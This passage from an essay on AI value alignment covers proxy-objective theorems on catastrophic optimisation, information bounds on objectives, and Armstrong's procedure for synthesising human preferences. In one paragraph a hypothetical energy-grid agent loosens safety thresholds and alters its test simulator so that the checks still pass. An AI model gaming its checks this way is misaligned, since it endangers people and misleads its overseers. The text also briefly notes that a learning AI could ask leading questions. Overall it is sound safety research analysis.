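The assumption that the feasible states with utility u or better form a bounded set, for every u, is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. With such a function, every feasible state has utility u or better once u is low enough, and the set of all feasible states is unbounded. So the theorem doesn't cover someone who thinks there is a worst possible outcome, even though an optimiser would push that person's world into the same extreme state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell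 could hardly have avoided this, since they conclude that utility becomes arbitrarily low, which is impossible if it has a lower limit, but a weaker conclusion would cover more people.

Neth proposes two conditions under which an optimiser that drives every omitted attribute to its floor misses the best outcome. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that is best by true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. *Actual Balance* is stronger, and holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. The optimiser then leaves things worse than they are today. In the same example, a world that starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty doesn't satisfy Actual Balance, but one that starts with 3 of each does, because its total is 6 and no feasible world without beauty exceeds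 4.25.

Actual Balance depends only on how a person ranks outcomes, so it doesn't require choosing a scale, which would affect the percentage of value lost. People can also try to judge whether it holds. Nearly everyone would say that the best achievable world without consciousness would be worse than the present one. It is harder to say this of the best achievable world without adventure, if that world also had no disease or poverty. The condition may therefore hold for some components of value and fail for others, and a designer who doesn't know which components are vital can't learn this from the theorem. Even where the condition holds, a world worse than today's may still be far from ruined.

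Neth's framework also measures the loss from using a simpler objective. This *ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the highest attainable true utility and the true utility that a proxy delivers. In the happiness and beauty example, the best state has about 3.32 units of each and a total of 6.64, so an optimiser that ends at 4.25 loses about 2.4. Finding and maximising the true utility function is worthwhile as long as any utility given up to do so is no greater than this loss. Armstrong makes the same comparison informally when he weighs the danger of dropping values against the benefits of elegance. However, calculating the loss requires the true utility function, which the designer was trying to do without.

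All these results describe where optimisation ends, and Neth stresses that they don't show how soon it gets there. They also concern proxies that omit values. The floor theorem extends to proxies made of entirely different attributes, such as a step count in place of health, because it requires only that the robot's own score rise with whatever the robot counts. But it doesn't apply to tradeoff proxies, which omit nothing.

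### Almost every outcome scored correctly

Cross and colleagues instead imagine that researchers train an agent until its value function g passes some test of similarity to the human value function f. The researchers then release the agent to optimise the world, and its optimising power grows without limit. Cross and colleagues call g *η-catastrophic* for f if the expected human value ends up at or below η for every set of starting probabilities and every optimiser. If η is the lowest value that humans give to any state, g is simply *catastrophic*.

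Their simplest test applies to a world with finitely many states, each scored from 0 to 1, and limits the share of states on which f and g disagree. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
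| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Cross and colleagues prove that if humans rate no state a perfect 1, and don't rate all states equally, a catastrophic value function can pass any test that tolerates a single wrong state. In an example with two railway switches, which have four possible settings, the agent agrees with the humans about three settings but still crashes the trains. One wrong score is also enough to cause a crash with ten switches, which have 1,024 settings, or with twenty, which have more than a million.

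The result is milder if humans do consider some states perfect. An agent is then catastrophic only if it misjudges every perfect state as well as overrating a terrible one. Otherwise a perfect state would tie with the terrible one for the top score, and some optimisers would choose the perfect state. With m perfect states among N, and at least three different human scores, a catastrophic function can pass only if the test tolerates m + 1 wrong states. However, an agent that scores a train crash and a perfect journey equally does not count as catastrophic under this definition, even though it is unfit to run a railway.

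Cross and colleagues' next test covers a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions have no jumps, and each one reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. They sample states and accept the agent if the probability that f and g differ by more than α is below β. They prove that for every such human value function, and for every α and β above zero, some catastrophic value function passes the test.

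They prove it by constructing one. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.001, and the world is a line from 0 to 1 that the researchers sample evenly. The construction has three steps:

1. Copy f, but raise every score below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower every score above 0.95 to 0.95. No score changes by more than 0.05, which is within the tolerance.
2. At the state that humans consider worst, add a thin spike that reaches 1. At some other state, add a thin dip that reaches 0, so that the function still uses the whole scale.
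3. Make the spike and the dip each less than 0.0005 wide. Together they cover less than 0.001 of the line, so the function passes the test.

The tip of the spike is now the only state with a score of 1. As optimising power grows, nearly all the probability gathers around it, and human value falls to its minimum. A thinner spike can pass a stricter test. If researchers knew the worst state, they could rule out total catastrophe by checking that state every time. But a spike right beside it could still bring human value arbitrarily close to the minimum.

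Cross and colleagues describe this function as "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural functions that pass a strong test to be well aligned. That expectation is reasonable in a world with one dimension, where a spike must be thin to escape the test. In a world with ten, a region that spans a tenth of the range in every dimension occupies one part in ten billion, and a million evenly sampled states would almost certainly miss it. Real outcomes vary in far more than ten ways. A dangerous value function therefore needn't contain an unnatural spike, and could instead be wrong about a broad class of outcomes that nobody thought to test.

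### Errors that are small everywhere

The railway test and the sampling test limit how often the agent makes a large error, but not how large a rare error can be. Limiting the error at every state leads to the opposite conclusion.

Suppose that f and g never differ by more than e. Let x be the state that humans value most, and let y be the state that the agent chooses because it has the highest g. Then

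f(y) ≥ g(y) − e ≥ g(x) − e ≥ f(x) − 2e.

The first inequality holds because g overrates y by at most e, the second because no state has a higher g than y, and the third because g underrates x by at most e. Optimising the wrong function therefore loses at most 2e, however powerful the optimiser is. If no score is off by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.02.

The factor of two is necessary. Suppose humans score two states 0.8 and 0.6, and the agent scores both 0.7. Each of the agent's scores is off by 0.1, but the agent may pick the worse state and lose 0.2.

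A small average error gives no such protection. If a railway has ten switches and only one combination of their settings is scored wrongly, the average error is less than 0.001 but the largest error is 1. An optimiser selects the state with the highest score, and overestimates are disproportionately common among the highest scores, so a strong optimiser tends to select a rare mistake that a random choice would almost never hit.

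Overrating and underrating also do different amounts of harm. Only two errors enter the derivation, underrating x and overrating y. An objective can badly underrate most good outcomes and still be safe if it scores one excellent, achievable outcome correctly, but it is unsafe if it overrates by much even one terrible outcome that the agent can reach.

In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* (2026), a post summarising the paper, Cross acknowledges that this kind of condition rules out the worst value functions, but says that guaranteeing it seems infeasible because a change in one small region can drastically change the largest error. Sampling more states doesn't solve the problem unless the researchers also know how quickly scores can change from one state to the next, because there could be a spike between any two samples.

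So whether human values are fragile depends on how one measures "slightly wrong". Strongly optimising a version of human values can be ruinous even if that version is rarely wrong, but not if it is never far wrong.

The same reasoning covers omissions. Suppose a person's score is a sum, and one component always contributes between 0 and 0.1. Leaving that component out creates an error of at most 0.1. If the components instead combine like a geometric mean, the error can be nearly as large as the whole scale, so the guarantee is useless.

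### Every attribute included, and still a bad outcome

The most important result for complete synthesis concerns tradeoff proxies. Cross and colleagues adapt Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model so that the agent's score rises with every attribute humans care about and can be wrong only in how it weighs those attributes against each other.

Such an agent always heads for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Anywhere else, it could raise its score by improving one attribute without lowering the others. But humans may value some parts of the frontier much less than others. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the attributes have limits, an η-catastrophic objective of this kind exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a human value of η or less. For every point on the frontier, they construct a function that rises with every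 attribute and has its only peak at that point. An agent of this kind can therefore end up at the worst point on the frontier, but not in any state worse than that.

The restaurant agent shows how much value can be lost when an objective has the wrong weights. Its owners value satisfaction (s) and meals (m) as 2s + m. Suppose that, in suitable units, the budget allows any combination in which s² + m² is at most 100. The owners' favourite is about 8.9 units of satisfaction and 4.5 of meals, which they score at 22.4. An agent that maximises s + 2m instead chooses about 4.5 units of satisfaction and 8.9 of meals, which the owners score at 17.9, a fifth less.

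Now suppose the agent maximises m + s²/40. Any gain in satisfaction still raises its score, but the first few units add too little to justify the meals they displace, and later units don't add enough to make up the loss. The agent therefore serves 10 units of meals and provides no satisfaction, just as it would if its objective had no term for satisfaction. The owners score this outcome at 10, less than half of what they could have had. If their values combined like a geometric mean, they would score it at zero.

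An objective that responds to every attribute does rule out some bad outcomes. The restaurant can't end up with few meals and no satisfaction, because it could then serve more meals without lowering satisfaction. Cross and colleagues show that total catastrophe requires the set of feasible states to include at least one that, compared with each of the others, is better in some attribute and worse in another. They consider such sets possible but unnatural, and say the same of sets in which no wrong trade-off could do any harm.

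Including every preference is therefore not a sufficient safeguard, because it puts the outcome on the frontier, but where on the frontier depends on the weights. The list of attributes may also be less complete than it looks. Cross points out that a real agent with only these two attributes might pay for the robbery of a richer restaurant, because neither attribute captures what is wrong with robbery.

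The formula m + s²/40 is far from 2s + m, and the theorem doesn't require the two to be close. When values add up, the argument about errors at every state limits the loss that wrong weights can cause. If each component is scored from 0 to 1, and the true weights and the agent's weights each sum to 1, the loss is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. With ten components whose true weights are 0.1, and an error of 0.01 in each, the loss is at most 0.1. Weighting fragility fails in this case, since moderately accurate weights are enough to prevent ruin. The limit depends on each component having a minimum and a maximum. Without them, a small error in the exchange rate between two goods can cause growing losses as an optimiser trades ever larger amounts.

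*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also distinguishes misalignment in the broad sense from the much stronger kind needed for a catastrophe. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea has an undesirable goal, so it is misaligned in the broad sense. For a catastrophe, an agent must value some goal so highly that, for the agent, an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity.

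### From possible to likely

Cross and colleagues prove that bad value functions can pass their tests, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. To show this, they would need a probability for each value function that training might produce. One candidate is a simplicity prior, which gives simpler functions a higher probability, and there is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. But simplicity depends on which universal Turing machine (an idealised computer) is used to measure the length of a program. Cross reports that the choice of machine can make the probability of catastrophe as large or small as one likes. A useful estimate would need a machine whose biases match those of a real learning algorithm.

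Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result doesn't have this gap, because it covers every incomplete objective, but it applies only to worlds with low enough floors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, aim for a result that covers nearly all fixed objectives defined over outcomes. They compare two robots. A humanoid robot that acts at random falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that expertly pursues a random goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

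They then ask how much information an objective must contain about what people want in order to keep a very capable agent above the threshold. Their answer is a lower bound:

bits of information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it aimed for it. D measures how far the threshold lies above what a random goal would deliver. Dividing by p reflects the need for contingency plans. The designer doesn't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so the objective must identify enough of them for at least one to be within reach.

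The bound depends heavily on its inputs. If the threshold is 0.5, a random goal delivers about 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or only about 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far larger. For an AI that maintains software, an outcome is a whole future history of requests, data and logs. Describing one might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

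Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such failures for anyone to list in advance.

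The main weakness of their theorem is its assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values aren't like that, since someone who learns that a train crash is bad in one city can infer that it is bad in the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, although the groups are still independent. They argue that grouping would help little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is convincing for narrow groups, but a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a group as broad as "everyone is alive and free". For groups like that, p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits.

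If the bound is anywhere near as large as Marklund and colleagues believe, it supports part of Armstrong's case, since a short objective couldn't hold enough information and a synthesis of thousands of preferences would hold more. But Marklund and colleagues expect any practical objective to fall short, even one learned from large amounts of human feedback, so they recommend limiting the agent's capabilities instead. They prove that a suitably weak optimiser can improve on random behaviour even when its objective contains very little information. Cross and colleagues also favour limits on optimisation, such as quantilizers, which pick from a top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people revise the objective as the robot works.

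## How a complete synthesis is built from partial preferences

A complete synthesis needs sound weights as well as a full list of values. Armstrong's 2019 research agenda describes how an AI could try to produce both for one person at one moment. The procedure starts from small judgements in the person's head and ends with a single utility function.

### Why watching people is not enough

People make mistakes, so their choices don't always reveal their preferences. An AI that tries to learn what people want by watching what they do will get their preferences wrong if it can't tell which choices are mistakes.

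A person who eats bacon every morning may love bacon and choose well. They may instead hate it and always pick what they like least, or have no preferences and eat it by reflex. All three explanations predict the same breakfasts, so watching more breakfasts won't help the AI choose between them.

Most people would dismiss the second and third accounts as contrived, but in a 2018 paper Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that an AI can't do the same by preferring simpler explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. They write a person's behaviour as π = p(R), where R is a *reward function* that scores outcomes by the person's preferences and p is a *planner* that turns those scores into actions. Many pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour, and some of the wrong pairs are very simple, because they add only a few symbols to a description of the behaviour. One is a perfect planner with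 a reward for doing exactly what the person does. Another is a perfectly bad planner with the opposite reward, and a third is a planner that ignores rewards altogether. The right pair has to contain a good deal more information, because it must separate the person's mistakes from their tastes. For example, people make a mistake when an irrelevant number sways their estimate of a price, but not when they pay extra for better chocolate.

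The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this shows only that the right pair is complicated. Occam's razor would fail only if the right pair were more complicated than the shortest description of the behaviour, and that description might itself consist of the right planner and reward. The three silly pairs would then be slightly longer, because each contains a description of the behaviour plus something extra. He added that the same argument would count against physics, where one can also split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in silly ways.

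Armstrong replied that nobody has found a simple way to get from a person's behaviour to a list of their biases. He added that Occam's razor can't distinguish the right planner and reward from the same pair with both signs reversed. Kokotajlo thought this would ruin Occam's razor in every field, but a wrong choice does more harm in some fields than in others. Two theories of an orbit that differ only by a double negative give the same predictions, so a physicist can use either. An AI that adopted the reversed version of someone's preferences would work to bring about whatever they like least. Kokotajlo still suspects that Armstrong's conclusion is true, because the shortest account of a brain probably has many parts, and people would still have to argue about which of them count as preferences.

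Looking inside an agent's head doesn't by itself reveal its preferences either. In a later online talk, Armstrong imagined a diagram of an agent in which one box holds its knowledge, another holds its preferences, and both feed into its actions. If the labels were erased, nobody could tell which box was which, because both play the same role in the diagram. Telling them apart requires an assumption, and Armstrong thinks programmers already make such assumptions without noticing. When a clickbait filter removes a good article, the programmer calls this a bug and fixes it, but the programmer used their own values to judge that the article was good. Such fixes tend to work because people's values are so similar.

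### Judgements inside mental models

Armstrong assumes that preferences are the comparisons people make in their mental models. He acknowledges that he chose this definition and that nothing in the universe forces anyone to adopt it. The definition avoids the 2018 problem because mental models are part of how the brain works, not part of behaviour. It also explains why people's words can mislead, since someone who lies about what they want usually has one thing in mind and says another.

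Armstrong defines partial preferences in *Partial preferences and models*, using the example of a choice between running and walking with the rest of the world held constant. The model behind that choice might include future health, present tiredness and what passers-by will think, or it might include only a monster chasing the runner.

A considered opinion is usually a collection of preferences rather than a single partial preference. Armstrong imagines that during the fire at Notre-Dame, ten firefighters could have gone in to save a relic, with a 10% chance that all of them would die. In deciding whether they should, he considers the relic's age, the people who would miss it, and the years of life the firefighters could lose, and he warns himself against favouring the status quo. He counts this as a collection of preferences and meta-preferences tied together by reasoning. "It's never worth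 a life to save an object" would be a simple partial preference, because it needs only one model and one comparison.

At any moment, a person has very few such models in mind, so the AI has to prompt more of them. Armstrong would use *one-step hypotheticals*, questions about situations that the person can picture without a long build-up. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is acceptable, however odd, but a lengthy story isn't, since hearing it could change the person's opinion. *A theory of human values*, Armstrong's March 2019 outline, also counts the answers people would have given. A man who would have wanted sushi if he had walked past the restaurant has that preference even if he took another street. The outline excludes anything a person would endorse only in an unreasonable situation, because drugs or brain surgery could make people endorse almost anything.

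This scaled back an earlier, more ambitious idea. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, the AI predicts how strongly the person would hold a value in many possible futures and averages the results, with each day counting 0.1% less than the day before. The post gives the example of someone who has never thought about liposuction. They will come to oppose it if the first description they hear begins "lazy people can cheat by", but approve of it if that description begins "efficient people can optimise by". The average therefore depends on which futures the AI includes. Armstrong wanted it to include those in which the person's values develop naturally, and he called defining them exactly a critical problem that he had yet to solve.

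Short questions reduce that problem but don't remove it. Each of those openings is only five words long and would fit easily into a one-step hypothetical. An AI that was already maximising the objective it was learning would also have a reason to ask leading questions, because some answers would be easier to satisfy than others. Armstrong relies on his separate work on removing that incentive.

### Connecting concepts to the world

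An AI can't use the statement "I wish I was rich" until it can connect "I" and "rich" to things in the world. Philosophers call this the *symbol grounding problem*, and Armstrong treats it as a matter of prediction. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he supposes that a theory links some pattern of brain activity to hunger. The theory is good if the pattern tends to come before meals, but if it appears only when the person is having sex, the theory is wrong and the pattern probably relates to sex instead. The risk is that a researcher who is free to define patterns in complicated ways will always find one that happens to match.

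Most concepts come with what Armstrong calls a *web of connotations*, a set of other concepts that usually go along with them. His example is the preference for "natural" products, which people tend to think of as healthy, traditional and non-polluting. In ordinary life, an AI hardly needs to know which of these qualities the person cares about, because they occur together. New technologies might separate them, and the AI would then try to satisfy each connotation separately.

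Readers of the agenda raised harder cases. One reader valued the existence of positive conscious experiences, but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one, and did not see how standard machine learning would find out. Armstrong agreed that it could not yet do this. This gap is serious for an argument that starts from value fragility, because consciousness is one of the three values whose loss Yudkowsky expects to ruin the future.

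Charlie, a commenter on *A theory of human values*, worried that an AI looking for human values in its most predictive model of the world might conclude that "Charlie wants to emit CO2", since he reliably does so. He suggested that the AI keep a second model for finding values, which predicts less well but makes human concepts simple. Somebody must then decide which concepts count as human ones, which is a new form of the problem of mistakes and tastes.

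### From comparisons to scores

By this stage the AI has a very large number of narrow comparisons, but it could satisfy them all and still not know what to do in a new situation. Armstrong next proposes grouping similar comparisons and generalising from each group. Someone's fear of a particular alley might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. Preferences for seeing a particular film with a particular friend would contribute to broader ones about films and company, and the AI would have to work out whether a friend present only in virtual reality counts as company. Each generalised preference ranks all possible worlds, but only by its own narrow criterion.

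Armstrong expects machine learning to do the grouping, with some help from meta-preferences. For example, a person who wants to be free of bias has some idea of what bias is, and the AI could use that idea to sort their other preferences.

The synthesis must also turn the comparisons into numbers. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, all equally strongly, and each preference should correspond to a gap of 1 between the two scores. This is impossible, because gaps of 1 from A to B and from B to C make a gap of 2 from A to C. One solution is to choose the scores that minimise the sum of the squared errors. This puts A above B by 2/3, B above C by 2/3, and A above C by 4/3, which is also the distance Armstrong reports in *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences*.

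The same method can handle circular preferences. *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited* gives the example of a person who thinks that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise round the coast. With three cities and three equally strong preferences, the total error is smallest when every city gets the same score, which removes the contradiction but also discards the person's opinion about which cities are nicer.

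### Putting preferences on one scale

The AI has to put preferences on a common scale before adding them, because otherwise a preference with large numbers would dominate the total. Armstrong said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he had found no scaling method with all the properties he wanted. The one he was using scores the best possible outcome 1 and the average outcome 0. The AI then multiplies each preference by a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels about it, and adds up the results.

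The example of the bacon eater shows how this produces compromises. In his 2018 post, Armstrong gives always indulging a score of 1 for bacon and 0 for slimness, and never indulging 0 and 1. He gives no scores for anything in between, so suppose that indulging sometimes scores 0.7 for each. With equal weights of 0.5, "always" and "never" both get 0.5 and "sometimes" gets 0.7, so the AI chooses "sometimes". The scaling makes no difference here because both preferences have the same scores in reverse order.

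It can make a difference, though, because the "average outcome" depends on how one lists the options, as Armstrong points out in another post, *Best utility normalisation method to date?* Suppose the AI lists "always" three times, as bacon at home, at a café and at work, although neither preference distinguishes between them. The average bacon score rises from 0.57 to 0.74 and the average slimness score falls from 0.57 to 0.34. The best option is now only 0.26 above the average for bacon, against 0.66 for slimness, so the scaling stretches the bacon scores about two and a half times as much as the slimness scores. With equal weights, "always" now gets 0.24 and "sometimes" gets 0.20, so the redundant entries have changed the person's diet.

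The post proposes a different zero point, based on a lottery that picks one preference at random, in proportion to its weight, and uses it to determine the outcome. Each preference's zero is its expected score in this lottery. Extra copies of "always" no longer matter, since the bacon preference would lead to bacon whatever the label. But Armstrong noticed that the new method counts weights twice. If bacon has 80% of the weight and slimness 20%, the bacon preference has an expected score of 0.8 and only 0.2 left to gain, while slimness has 0.8 to gain. Dividing by these gaps and then applying the weights gives bacon sixteen times the influence of slimness, when it should have four times. He saw some obvious fixes, but each caused other problems.

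These details matter because wrong trade-offs between preferences can be ruinous, and here the trade-offs depend partly on a technical choice that the person never made and might not understand.

### The 2018 formula

Armstrong's earlier post describes the weighted sum in more detail. It separates two things, the statements a person agrees with and the rewards that those statements support. "I like eating bacon" is a statement, or *value*, v. The reward R that it supports is a function that scores each possible future by how much bacon the person gets. The final reward is

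Θ = the sum, over every value v and every candidate reward R, of w(v) × θ(v, R) × R.

Here w(v) is the value's weight, from 0 to 100, and θ(v, R) is how far the value endorses the reward, from −1 to 1. For the bacon eater, each value fully endorses its own reward, so the formula reduces to the weight of "I like eating bacon" times the bacon reward, plus the weight of "I want to keep slim" times the slimness reward.

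Armstrong explained that he separated a preference's weight from its endorsement to distinguish three attitudes: "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight". Someone with the first attitude endorses the slimness reward, and someone with the second endorses its opposite. Someone with the third opposes both rewards because they want neither to matter. The separation seems fussy, and one commenter gave up on the post partly because of it.

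Suppose that "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 60, and "I'm not worried about my weight" has a weight of 40 and an endorsement of −1 for the slimness reward. That reward's weight becomes 60 − 40 = 20. If the carefree value had a weight of 80 instead, the same sum would give −20, and the AI would start making the person fatter when they only wanted to stop thinking about their weight. Armstrong therefore changes the formula so that such an attitude can reduce a reward's weight to zero but not below.

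### Preferences about what sort of person to be

Maximising a sum of preferences can leave some of them entirely unsatisfied. Armstrong accepts this for preferences about the world. He cares about reducing both poverty and the risk of human extinction, and wouldn't mind working on only one if that did the most good. But he also values being generous and reading interesting books, and he would complain if he never read again, however generous he became. He calls these *identity preferences*, because they concern the sort of person someone wants to be. Wanting to understand black holes oneself is an identity preference, while wanting some human to understand them is a preference about the world.

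For identity preferences his default is a *soft minimum*, which gives more say to whichever preference is doing worst. For generosity G and reading R, with weights λ, it is

λ_G × G × e^(−G) / (e^(−G) + e^(−R)) + λ_R × R × e^(−R) / (e^(−G) + e^(−R)).

The fractions add up to one, and the lower score gets the larger fraction. With both weights at 1, a life with 5 units of generosity and 5 of reading scores 5. A life with 7 units of generosity and 3 of reading scores about 3.1, and one with 10 and 0 scores almost nothing. All three lives would score 10 under a plain sum.

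The protection this gives depends on the units. If generosity and reading run from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 10, a life with a full unit of one and none of the other scores 0.27, compared with 0.5 for half a unit of each. On that scale, a big enough gain in one could still justify giving up the other. To guarantee that no value disappears, a designer would have to choose a sharper curve, and so decide how close the person's values are to a strict minimum.

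Armstrong is flexible about where the line between the two kinds falls. *A theory of human values* says the real distinction is between preferences that people would rather add and those that they would rather combine by a soft minimum, and suggests that the AI could ask people which they prefer. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) provides a little evidence from a related case. It asked people how to combine the preferences of different groups, and compared the sum with the *Nash product*, which multiplies the groups' benefits. People strongly preferred the product's recommendations. Like the soft minimum, the product penalises any result that leaves one party with nothing. The study concerned compromises between groups, though, and people may be more willing to sacrifice one of their own wishes than somebody else's.

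### Letting meta-preferences change the weights

So far the synthesis weights a person's preferences only by their strength. To account for meta-preferences, the AI first combines them in the same way as ordinary preferences, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic reply, describes this as sorting the preferences into levels and working down from the top, updating the procedure after each level.

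Suppose the bacon eater's two values, bacon and slimness, each have a weight of 50, and the bacon eater also holds, with a weight of 37.5, that short-term wishes should count for less. This preference fully opposes the wish for bacon, so that wish's weight falls to 12.5. The shares are then 0.2 for bacon and 0.8 for slimness, and the sum favours never eating bacon.

| Choice | Sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum, weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Soft minimum, weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
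|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Sometimes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Never | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The sum switches from "sometimes" to "never" once slimness has more than 70% of the weight. Above that, the wish for bacon is still in the objective but has no effect on breakfast. If the person regards both wishes as part of who they are, the AI uses the soft minimum and keeps "sometimes".

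With these numbers, the soft minimum would choose "sometimes" even if bacon's weight fell to zero, because a low bacon score still reduces the influence of slimness. Changing the weights is therefore a poor way to make an identity preference matter less. *A theory of human values* instead proposes moving the preference's "natural zero", the level from which the AI starts counting. If 2 is added to every bacon score, bacon is no longer the lowest-scoring preference. With equal weights, "never" then scores 0.63, "sometimes" 0.47 and "always" 0.07, so the AI chooses "never".

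A higher-level preference doesn't automatically override a lower-level one, so a vague desire to live by some formal standard needn't override a strong love for a particular person. Each meta-preference may refer only to preferences on lower levels, which prevents most circular references. Meta-preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish to penalise all simple wishes (itself a simple wish), remain an unsolved problem in the agenda.

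People can also have views about the synthesis itself. A philosopher might want meta-preferences to count for more than they do by default. Armstrong allows such views, but he has the AI combine them by the default method first, even if people holding those views reject that method, so that the process always reaches an answer. He also restricts their form. They can specify what the AI does at a certain step, as in "Simple preferences should get extra weight", but they can't dictate the result. This restriction is Armstrong's own judgement, and it excludes the wish he considers most dangerous, "The final utility function should be simple".

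### Should the result be a utility function?

Human preferences don't form a utility function. Armstrong says he wants to build one from them because it would be stable, not because he especially admires utility functions. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he describes someone who swaps a chocolate mousse for a cherry pie, then swaps that for a maple pie. If they also preferred the mousse to the maple pie, they could keep trading in a circle. In practice they would notice and stop, but the dessert they ended up with would depend on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects similar pressures to push all of a person's preferences towards consistency once people can modify their own minds, through a process that nobody controls. He would rather start with an adequate utility function than hope that this process turns out well.

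Stability is a drawback if the first version of the synthesis is mistaken. A commenter on *A theory of human values* feared that the scheme would lock in people's present values before anyone had worked out how to do moral philosophy properly.

Other critics object to the single scale. Eckersley (2019), whose paper is subtitled "or why your AGI [artificial general intelligence] should not have a utility function", argues that utility functions cause problems when an agent must pursue several independent objectives that can't be reduced to one another. He draws on impossibility theorems in ethics, which appear to show that no formal definition of a good outcome for a population can satisfy all of people's strong moral intuitions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) rejects a broader set of assumptions, including that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of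 preferences that a utility function can represent, and that expected utility is the standard for rational choice.

Someone who can't decide between a career in music and one in law may still be undecided when the law firm offers another hundred pounds a year. If they had valued the two careers equally, the extra money would have settled it. So they seem to regard neither career as better, but they don't seem to regard them as equal either. A utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

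Armstrong replies that people who distrust utility functions usually have simple ones in mind, but a utility function can be as complicated as necessary. One that gives 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any of them captures a strict morality of duty. Another could depend on the order in which a person encounters their options, if that is how the person wants their preferences to work. He concludes that insisting on a utility function loses nothing in theory, although something may be lost in building it.

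The reply works against the claim that utility functions are too crude to describe what people do. It is weaker against Eckersley's objection that a single number settles questions on which the person has no settled view. A sufficiently complicated function could reproduce the undecided person's every choice, including turning down the hundred pounds. But it would still rank the two careers, and a powerful AI would act on that ranking. The ranking would come from the synthesis and would depend even on details such as how the AI listed the options when it scaled the scores.

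The argument from stability doesn't automatically justify filling in every comparison either. The dessert lover gets into trouble because their preferences run in a circle, which is a reason to remove the circle. The person with two careers in mind is only missing a comparison, and can avoid being led into a loss by refusing anything worse than an option they have already given up. Armstrong could answer that an AI has to do something when it meets a choice the person can't make. That is true, but the AI could leave the choice to the person.

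### What has been tried

The fullest demonstration is *Full toy model for preference learning*, which Armstrong published in October 2019. It follows an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") from a conveyor belt into bins for a thousand time steps. The robot has inconsistent preferences of the kind that sloppy training might produce. The strength of its answers changes when the same question is worded differently, so each preference has an average weight and a measure of how much the answers vary.

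The first synthesis gives sensible scores for the bins and very odd ones for the belt. The robot dislikes seeing any object move along the belt, yet some positions on the belt get a positive score for bleggs. The robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg anywhere else, so nothing connects the two groups of situations. Armstrong's method therefore gives them the same average score, which puts some of the belt above zero. The robot's meta-preferences then correct this. One is that only preferences about the bins should matter, and it has enough weight to remove all the preferences about the belt. Another brings the treatment of bleggs closer to that of rubes, but isn't strong enough to make them equal.

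The example shows that the steps fit together and produce an answer. It doesn't test the hardest of them, because Armstrong supplied the robot's preferences himself, assumed that its concepts already referred to the right things, and asserted that machine learning would recognise the differences in wording as noise. He had looked for a real machine-learning agent to use instead, but found none transparent enough. A commenter also doubted that real people's answers to questions could supply the weights, because people find it hard to use a scale consistently when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and don't notice that they are doing it badly.

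Armstrong gave the agenda a chance of just over 10% of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches. When a reader asked for an open problem to work on, he suggested making the toy model work better and in more general settings. In his later talk, he said he was planning experiments with someone at DeepMind. His larger hope was to use the huge psychological literature on which human judgements are biases. An AI can't use this research until it has enough assumptions to interpret it, and he guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest.

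## Deciding which preferences to keep, weaken or drop

An AI that followed Armstrong's procedure would collect many preferences that fit badly with the rest, such as passing moods, old prejudices and convictions that contradict one another. Armstrong would keep nearly all of them, whereas a philosopher would usually remove or reconcile them. Armstrong thinks human values are fragile and nobody knows which ones are safe to lose.

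Hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering, is one of the tidy systems Armstrong considers too elegant. Applied to a novelist who loves her daughter, hates lies and enjoys wine, it would count her enjoyment of wine directly but her other values only through the feelings that come with them. An AI could therefore give her the pleasure of a finished novel and a happy daughter while she has neither. This outcome fails both of Armstrong's tests of adequacy, because it is a disaster by her current values and because some of her strongest values had almost no influence on it, although nothing else she wants opposes them.

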